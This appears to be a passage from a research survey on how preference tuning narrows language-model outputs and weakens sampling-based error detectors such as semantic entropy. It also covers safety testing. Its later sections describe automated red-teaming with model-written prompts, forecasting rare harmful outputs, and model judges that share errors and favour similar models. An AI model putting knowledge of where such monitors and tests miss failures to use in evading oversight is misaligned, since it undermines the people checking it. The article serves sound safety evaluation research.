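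*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward so that agreement between samples becomes a better guide to correctness. Ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer zero, whether the wrong answers agree or differ. The paper's method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each question and adds a second reward, which is larger for right answers that agree with the other seven and for wrong answers that differ from them. For example, if four answers are right and identical, each wrong answer gets 4/7 of the second reward when the four wrong answers are identical, and all of it when they all differ.

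When the second reward was used alone, accuracy on HotpotQA, the factual questions used for training, fell to about 3 per cent, because a model can earn that reward by giving many different wrong answers. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the reward of 1 for a right answer and gradually raise the weight on the second reward from 0.8 to 1.2. Starting with the lower weight matters because the higher one can favour wrong answers. If one answer is right and seven different ones are wrong, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns the full second reward, which is 0.8 early in training but 1.2 at the end. The final weight therefore discourages the rare right answer on questions that the model still nearly always gets wrong.

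The table gives averages over HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. The starting models are instruct models, although the paper calls them "base". CSR's confidence comes from semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning.

| Model | ECE: start | After RLVR | After CSR | AUROC: start | After RLVR | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
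| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

CSR improved both measures for all three models, and its average accuracy was within 0.02 of RLVR's. The gains extended to question sets the models hadn't been trained on. RLVR had little effect on calibration, although the paper describes it as degrading calibration. Much of the damage may have happened earlier, since the starting models were already tuned.

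Yu and colleagues also compared CSR with RLCR, which rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. RLCR lowered average ECE for all three models, bringing their stated confidence closer to their average accuracy. But it also lowered AUROC, to between 0.68 and 0.70, which means the stated confidence became less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because CSR's confidence used 16 samples per question and RLCR's came from a single answer.

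CSR preserves variety among wrong answers, where it signals that the model may be wrong, but makes right answers more uniform in meaning, so it doesn't restore diversity in general. This suits questions with one short factual answer, the only kind tested. For a programming task with many good solutions, the same reward would penalise a correct but unusual solution unless the software that compares answers recognised it as equivalent to the others.

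## Error detection that compares repeated answers

Several tools for catching a language model's mistakes ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible error. Most need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial assistants that don't reveal their probabilities. But if tuning leads a model to give the same wrong answer every time, these tools find no disagreement and classify the answer as reliable.

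### Measuring disagreement

The best-known measure is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The simplest version then calculates

SE = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. Ten different answers would give 3.32 bits. If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

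The grouping can separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups because the date entails the year but not the reverse, and it wrongly flagged an error.

Self-consistency takes a majority vote among sampled answers and uses the winner's share of the votes as a confidence score. According to *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), SelfCheckGPT compares sampled responses directly instead of grouping matching answers, using their shared words, their similarity in meaning or the probability that they contradict each other.

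All these methods become less sensitive as a model's answers become more concentrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35 per cent of tests. If it gives that answer 99 per cent of the time, this rises to 90 per cent of tests. A user would need 29 samples in the first case and about 300 in the second to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one different answer.

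In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12 per cent of its wrong answers to questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles.

### Questions with only one answer

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often all of a model's answers to a question fall into one group. The tuned Qwen3-14B answered each of the 790 questions of TruthfulQA ten times at a temperature of 1. All ten answers formed a single group for 40 per cent of the questions when Liu compared their spelling, and for 79 per cent when Liu compared their embeddings. On the first 200 questions, the share with a single group by spelling was 1.0 per cent for the base model and 28.5 per cent for the tuned one. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 with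 the base model to 3.58 with the tuned one.

Post-training made this model's answers more alike. The effect was much smaller in other tuned models, with single-group rates of 5.5 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0 per cent for Mistral 7B and 0.5 per cent for an 8B Tulu 3 model.

The rates also depend heavily on how answers are grouped. The spelling method joins two answers if they share at least 40 per cent of their letter pairs. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share 70 per cent, so the method would join them. Liu calls this the most conservative method, but entailment, the usual basis for semantic entropy, put all the answers in one group for only 6 to 9 per cent of the 200 questions. Liu suggests that entailment wrongly separates answers that differ only in their details. That is plausible for long answers, but it doesn't show that the spelling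 method groups answers correctly.

When Liu used embeddings to group the answers, the single-group rate fell from 95.5 to 18.0 per cent as the similarity required was raised. On 50 questions, the rate for Mistral 7B was 78 per cent with one embedding model and 92 per cent with another, compared with 1.0 per cent with the spelling method on the larger set. The two embedding models barely agreed on which questions had the least variety, because the numbers of groups they found for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu nevertheless takes the two high rates as independent confirmation.

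The single-group rate also depends on answer length. The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu allowed the tuned Qwen model 100 tokens, its rate on 50 questions fell from 32 to 10 per cent, and at 200 tokens it was 8 per cent. Part of the original figure is therefore due to answers that were too short to differ much.

### The case against DPO

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. The evidence comes from two lines of models with public checkpoints, each tested on 200 questions with the spelling method.

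| Model line | Measure | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | Single group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| | Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | Single group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| | Average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

In the Zephyr line, DPO raised the number of questions whose answers all fell into one group from three to eight. This is weak evidence that one training stage was responsible, especially since SFT and DPO each lowered the average number of groups by almost the same amount. In the Tulu 3 line, the average rose after DPO and RLVR. Qwen3-14B showed by far the largest effect, but its developers haven't released an SFT checkpoint, so outside researchers can't tell which stage caused it.

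### Whether identical answers defeat the detector

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on single-group questions. This follows from the definition and would hold for any model, tuned or not, because every such question scores zero and AUROC counts ties as half.

The overall effect on error detection depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and is unanimous on 40, with 4 errors among the unanimous answers and 36 among the other 60. A detector that only registers whether the samples disagree would have an AUROC of 0.75. If 16 of the unanimous answers and 24 of the others were wrong instead, both groups would have the same error rate and the AUROC would be 0.5. Liu advises against relying on repeated sampling when the samples all agree on more than 5 per cent of questions. That rule would exclude the detector in the first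 case, where it is useful.

Semantic entropy performed poorly in Liu's tests. Its AUROC was 0.548 over all 790 questions when answers were grouped by spelling, and between 0.501 and 0.512 on 200 questions when they were grouped by entailment. Uniform answers can't explain most of the poor performance, because grouping by entailment produced a single group for at most 9 per cent of questions. On questions where grouping by spelling produced several groups, the AUROC was still only 0.572.

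The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw out popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently because it learned them from its training data. The grading also added noise because the small model that judged the answers agreed with labels based on the reference answers only 77 per cent of the time. Liu gives no detection score for a base model, so these results don't show that tuning made the detector worse.

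### Errors made with high confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Each model gave its most probable answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table covers answers with a confidence of at least 95 per cent.

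| Model | Confident errors: base | Tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The paper emphasises that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the last two columns are a better guide to how far a user can trust high confidence, and they still show a large deterioration. The change in accuracy is less clear, because the main results show it falling after tuning in every pair, while a breakdown by dataset shows it rising.

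The chat template accounts for only part of the increase. Without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models in the three pairs tested. In the Tulu 3 line, confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. DPO added the most errors, but SFT multiplied them by four and RLVR, which uses no preferences, added more than 200. The final model's answers formed a single group on only one of Liu's 200 questions, so higher token confidence doesn't always mean identical samples. The tasks also differed, since Huang and colleagues asked for only a name and Liu allowed whole sentences.

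Huang and colleagues then resampled answers to questions that the tuned models had got wrong with high confidence. At a temperature of 0.7, the same wrong name came back 68 per cent of the time for Mistral 7B and 72 per cent for Qwen3 8B. To test detectors, they took 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each of these models. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, barely better than guessing.

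A low score is almost inevitable because the test uses only the most confident answers. If a three-token answer has an average confidence of 95 per cent per token, the whole answer has a probability of about 86 per cent, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises it further. Most samples will therefore agree, whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the model is tuned or not. The test shows that repeated sampling adds little once a user has selected the most confident answers. Tuning did change the number of errors among those answers.

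The paper also reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. This would be the most direct evidence that tuning disables the method, but it is unclear which questions the figures cover, and they follow a test on confident errors alone. If the tuned figure comes from confident answers and the base figure from all answers, they aren't comparable. A score of 0.51 across all questions would also be hard to reconcile with other results for tuned models.

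### Tuned models on which the method works

Farquhar and colleagues used only tuned models in their 2024 study. In the main tests, they ran Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B Instruct on four sets of factual questions and one set of maths problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

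The scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF, while Mistral's developers say they used only supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF didn't visibly weaken the method here. However, the study included no base models, which might have scored higher, and the tuned models are now several generations old.

Results for somewhat newer models are lower but well above chance. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before any further training of the models, on three sets of factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) ranks semantic entropy first among individual detectors on trivia and biomedical questions. Every method did worse on a harder medical set, where semantic entropy scored 0.702.

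The questions and grading can affect AUROC as much as the model does. Bera and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven question sets and obtained AUROCs of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for their version of SelfCheckGPT. They graded answers by their similarity to a reference answer, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unusual. Differences in AUROC between papers are therefore weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

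Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Their tests nevertheless counted every kind of mistake, so the 0.790 score already reflects some that the method can't detect.

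Base models also make consistent mistakes, which is why majority voting lowered the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Tuning can add more by turning scattered guesses into one fixed guess, but removing its effects wouldn't eliminate consistent mistakes.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long answers, a false claim makes the next claim more likely to be false. For example, a model that invents a university for someone may go on to invent a degree there. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower on these follow-on errors than on the first error, although they were nearly four times as common. The study doesn't compare base and tuned models, so it provides no evidence that tuning causes this pattern.

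### Training models to disagree when they are wrong

Further training can make a tuned model's errors easier to detect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. They also used DPO to train the models to prefer a list of varied answers over a repetitive one. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.712 to 0.749 with varied fine-tuning, 0.746 with DPO and 0.761 with both.

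Ordinary SFT on single answers reached 0.736, so nearly half of the combined gain didn't depend on variety. The DPO result still shows that preference tuning can improve this kind of error detection when the preferences favour varied answers. All the varied answers had the same meaning, yet training on them increased differences in meaning mainly when the model was wrong. This may be because only the wording can vary when the model has learned the answer, whereas the answer itself may also change when it hasn't.

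Huang and colleagues changed the DPO objective instead. Standard DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Their version stops at a limit, which is lower when the reference model is uncertain. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with their version, compared with 2,409 with standard DPO. After one pass, the counts were 1,591 and 1,630, so the method mostly prevents damage from prolonged training.

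### When agreement is still informative

Repeated sampling detects errors best when a model's right answers agree and its wrong answers vary. This is more likely when the model is guessing between several names or numbers than when a question has a popular wrong answer. Users can check this by grading a few hundred answers from their own task and comparing the error rate of unanimous answers with that of the rest. Frequent unanimity is a problem only if many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

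Drawing more samples or raising the temperature helps less than one might expect. In Liu's tests, going from three samples to ten lowered the single-group rate from 46 to 40 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered it from 62 to 38 per cent on a smaller set. Base models could supply the samples instead, since their short answers tend to be well calibrated by meaning, but those samples would show the base model's uncertainty, which may not match the assistant's errors.

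### Signals that don't need varied answers

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a single answer. It can be above zero even when all sampled answers are the same. In the Zephyr line, it fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, about two thirds of the base value. On the TruthfulQA questions with a single spelling group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603.

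Token entropy detects errors better than a constant score would, but too weakly to rely on. Over all of TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.599, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.588 of a SelfCheckGPT-style comparison, and in half of the question categories wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. It did better on the maths problems of GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy there from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent, but keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0 per cent.

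In *The Alignment Paradox*, the entropy of the model's final layer was the best detector of errors among confident answers, with AUROCs of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. The answer's own probability was almost as good, at 0.661 and 0.723. Rejecting the 20 per cent of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6 to 77.7 per cent for Mistral and from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent for Qwen, but more than a fifth of the remaining answers were still wrong.

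*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores that a model produces before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as 10 and 0. The overall level of the scores, which the conversion discards, may carry extra information about uncertainty. By Liu's estimate, the method raises the AUROC on single-group questions from 0.5 to about 0.565.

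The model's internal states seem to retain more information about which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity in one layer of Mistral 7B to separate confident errors from confident correct answers. Probes near the end of the network had an AUROC of 0.809 for the base model and 0.804 after ten passes of DPO. Heavy preference tuning left this information almost intact, even though it made the model's stated answers more confident.

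Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. They can also fail on unfamiliar material. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a similar classifier scored 0.687 on average and did worse when its training questions differed from the test questions. On the hard medical set, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer scored 0.610, while sampling repeated answers scored 0.702.

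Combining signals helps detect errors, though perhaps less than the main results suggest. Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 features, including semantic entropy, token entropy and whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. It reached an AUROC of 0.812 on the seven question sets together, but versions trained and tested on one set at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Error rates ranged from 27 to 85 per cent across the sets, so the combined classifier may have scored higher partly because its features indicated which set a question came from.

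Information from outside the model is the most dependable check on errors that the model makes consistently and confidently. On 100 HotpotQA questions, supplying relevant passages raised the score for word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.123 to 0.783. Token entropy didn't predict which questions would benefit (AUROC 0.485), so a system that retrieved passages only when the model seemed unsure would have missed many of them. The checker must also be accurate. When Liu used a small entailment model to compare TruthfulQA answers with the reference answers, it detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.582.

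## Safety testing that depends on varied samples

Safety tools other than error detectors also need varied samples. Testers sample a model repeatedly to find rare failures, have models write test prompts, and use models as judges or as simulated people. Researchers have directly compared base and tuned models on simulating people and on how often different models agree. For finding rare failures and writing test prompts, the effect of preference tuning is mostly inferred from its effect on diversity in other settings.

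### Rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each answer, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in a hundred thousand.

When preference tuning makes a failure rarer, testers need more samples to find it. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, if a failure's reward is 0.5 below that of acceptable answers and β is 0.1, tuning makes the failure about 150 times less likely relative to those answers. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 answers would then occur about once in 150,000, and testers would need about 450,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it.

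If users see the same distribution as the tester, this lowers the expected number of failures in a million answers from 1,000 to about 7. But a test of 3,000 answers, which would almost certainly have caught the original failure, now has only a 2 per cent chance of catching it. A test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about how many will occur in a million answers, and weaker still if users choose a higher temperature or write prompts that make the failure more likely.

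Tuning can also make failures easier to find. If a model gives the same bad answer to a prompt every time, one sample from that prompt is enough to reveal it. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always triggers a failure and the rest never do. Drawing 300 answers to each of ten prompts gives a tester a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure, while drawing one answer to each of 3,000 prompts gives a 95 per cent chance. The more uniform a model's answers are, the more a tester gains from varying the prompts.

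Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test. They start with the probability pᵢ that query i produces the behaviour in question. If users send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will go as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability to −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test set, and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same fraction. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in ten thousand,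 the fraction is 2/3, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1.7 per cent.

Most of the experiments calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly instead of waiting for the model to produce it. This avoids drawing 3/p samples, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and misses answers that give the same information in other words.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake, in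 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

The tests included two Claude models and their base versions, but the reported errors pool all four, so they don't show whether tuning made the failures rarer or the forecasts worse. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which is unlikely to be true if attackers adapt.

### Test prompts written by a model

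Testers can have one model write prompts for another and use a classifier to flag harmful replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of producing these prompts with Gopher, a pretrained 280-billion-parameter model. Half a million questions from the pretrained model drew offensive replies 3.7 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the prompt-writing model for drawing such replies raised the rate to more than 40 per cent at the weakest KL penalty, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

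This experiment compares a base model with tuned versions, but the reward came from a classifier, not from anyone's preferences. As with a standard reward model, a repeated success received the same reward as the first, so the success rate is a poor measure of coverage. Developers may learn less from a generator that exposes one flaw 400 times than from one that exposes 37 different flaws.

Later methods try to prevent this repetition. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards exploration and measures the diversity of test prompts at different thresholds of reply toxicity. This resembles effective diversity, because varied prompts are of little use if they never reveal a problem. *DiveR-CT* (2024) explicitly trains for diversity as well as success. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that broad categories of harm can miss infrequent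 cases, and uses a more detailed list of risks.

None of this shows that an ordinary preference-tuned assistant writes a narrower range of tests than its base model would. That is plausible, given the narrowing in stories and poems, but testers can supply much of the variety themselves. For a separate test of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set an assistant up for a particular job. They combined 21 domains, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples, and asked for 35 prompts per combination. The 35 prompts in a combination could still be similar, but the researchers fixed the range of domains in advance.

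### Several models as judges

Repeated votes by one judge can't correct an error that it makes every time, but a panel of different models can if they don't all share the error, even if each model is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. This rises to 5.8 per cent if half of each judge's errors are common to all three, and to 10 per cent if they make exactly the same errors.

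Preference tuning could make each judge's answers more uniform without making the judges agree more with each other. Two models may each repeat one answer every time and still disagree with each other. So evidence of diversity loss within one model is not evidence that a panel of judges will fail.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement between models on multiple-choice questions:

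κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right on 60 per cent of four-option questions and always fully confident, they would agree on 41 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, κ is 0.49.

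Nine models then judged open-ended answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rated 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate. Shared mistakes could explain this without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark it as correct. All nine judges were instruct models, so the experiment can't show whether base models would be less biased.

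The paper's appendix compares base and instruct models on agreement. It includes two Falcon3 models with 7 billion parameters. One is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other uses a different design called Mamba. The table gives κ for each pair.

| Pair | Base versions | Instruct versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
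| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Agreement rose in every pair. Across 130 models, agreement also increased with accuracy, more steeply among instruct models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data, which would make SFT a more likely cause than preference tuning. The comparison covers all post-training, so it can't separate their effects.

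Part of the rise may reflect greater uniformity within each model rather than new agreement between them. Because κ uses the models' probabilities, it goes up when both models become more confident in an answer they already shared. Suppose two models favour the same option on every four-option question, and that option is right 60 per cent of the time. If each gives it a probability of 70 per cent and divides the rest evenly, κ is 0.31. If each gives it 100 per cent, κ is 1, although neither has changed its favourite. A version of κ that ignores confidence showed the same increase with accuracy, but the table uses the version with probabilities.

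### One model as many simulated people

The method researchers use to simulate survey respondents could also simulate users for testing an assistant before release, but only if the simulated users differ from one another as much as real ones do.

Simulated people often don't vary as real people do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, introduced SSDataBench, a benchmark that compares data generated by 15 models with seven real surveys. When the models had little information about each person, they tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found that among people simulated by 28 models, one opinion predicted the others much better than it does among real Americans.

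Simulated users can leave out some kinds of people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models up to 500 demographic profiles and asked each simulated person to tick every option that applied. Across three surveys, nobody ticked the option in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option. Two of five models produced nobody who had visited an emergency room, although 22 per cent of real respondents had. A medical assistant tested on those simulated users would never be tested on such a patient. When Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead, no option was empty, but that is almost guaranteed because any probability above zero counts as non-empty.

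These three studies compare models with people, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from tuning. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models directly with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics. The models either answered as individual people, in their own words, or estimated the distribution of answers directly. The table gives the average error. A perfect match with the real survey scores 0, and assuming that all four options are equally popular scores 0.271.

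| Model | Simulated people: base | Tuned | Direct estimate: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better than the tuned models at simulating people, even though the researchers sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5. But the base models were still not good at it, and on this measure they barely did better than assuming that every option was equally popular. They did better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses on ordered options. The tuned models did better on two of the three direct estimates.

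Tuned models can exaggerate differences between groups while losing other kinds of variety. Differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about twice as large in the tuned models' answers as in the real survey, and about 70 per cent as large in the base models' answers. A tester who checked only whether answers differed between profiles could mistake stereotypes for realistic diversity. Models that can no longer take a side on request, as happened to some after one-sided training, would instead understate the differences between groups.

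The comparison again covers all post-training, and the base models saw an interview transcript while the tuned ones saw an instruction. Jang and colleagues provide a control for the amount of training. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more pretraining on non-instruction text, followed specified distributions about as well as the original base model (errors of 0.17 and 0.20), while the instruct model's error was 0.54, so more training doesn't by itself make a model worse at this. In their survey simulation, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 per cent of the combinations of person and question they repeated.

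The size and even the direction of the error vary by question. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o's answers to one question didn't vary at all, although people's did, and its answers to another varied slightly more than people's. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on survey answers reduced its spread on that second question from 1.17 times the human level to 0.73 times, so training on human data can overcorrect.

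Matching the variety of human answers may not be enough when a test is meant to predict how people would respond to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to real ones was only weakly related to how well they predicted the effects of the interventions. Choosing models and prompts for realism sometimes made those predictions worse.
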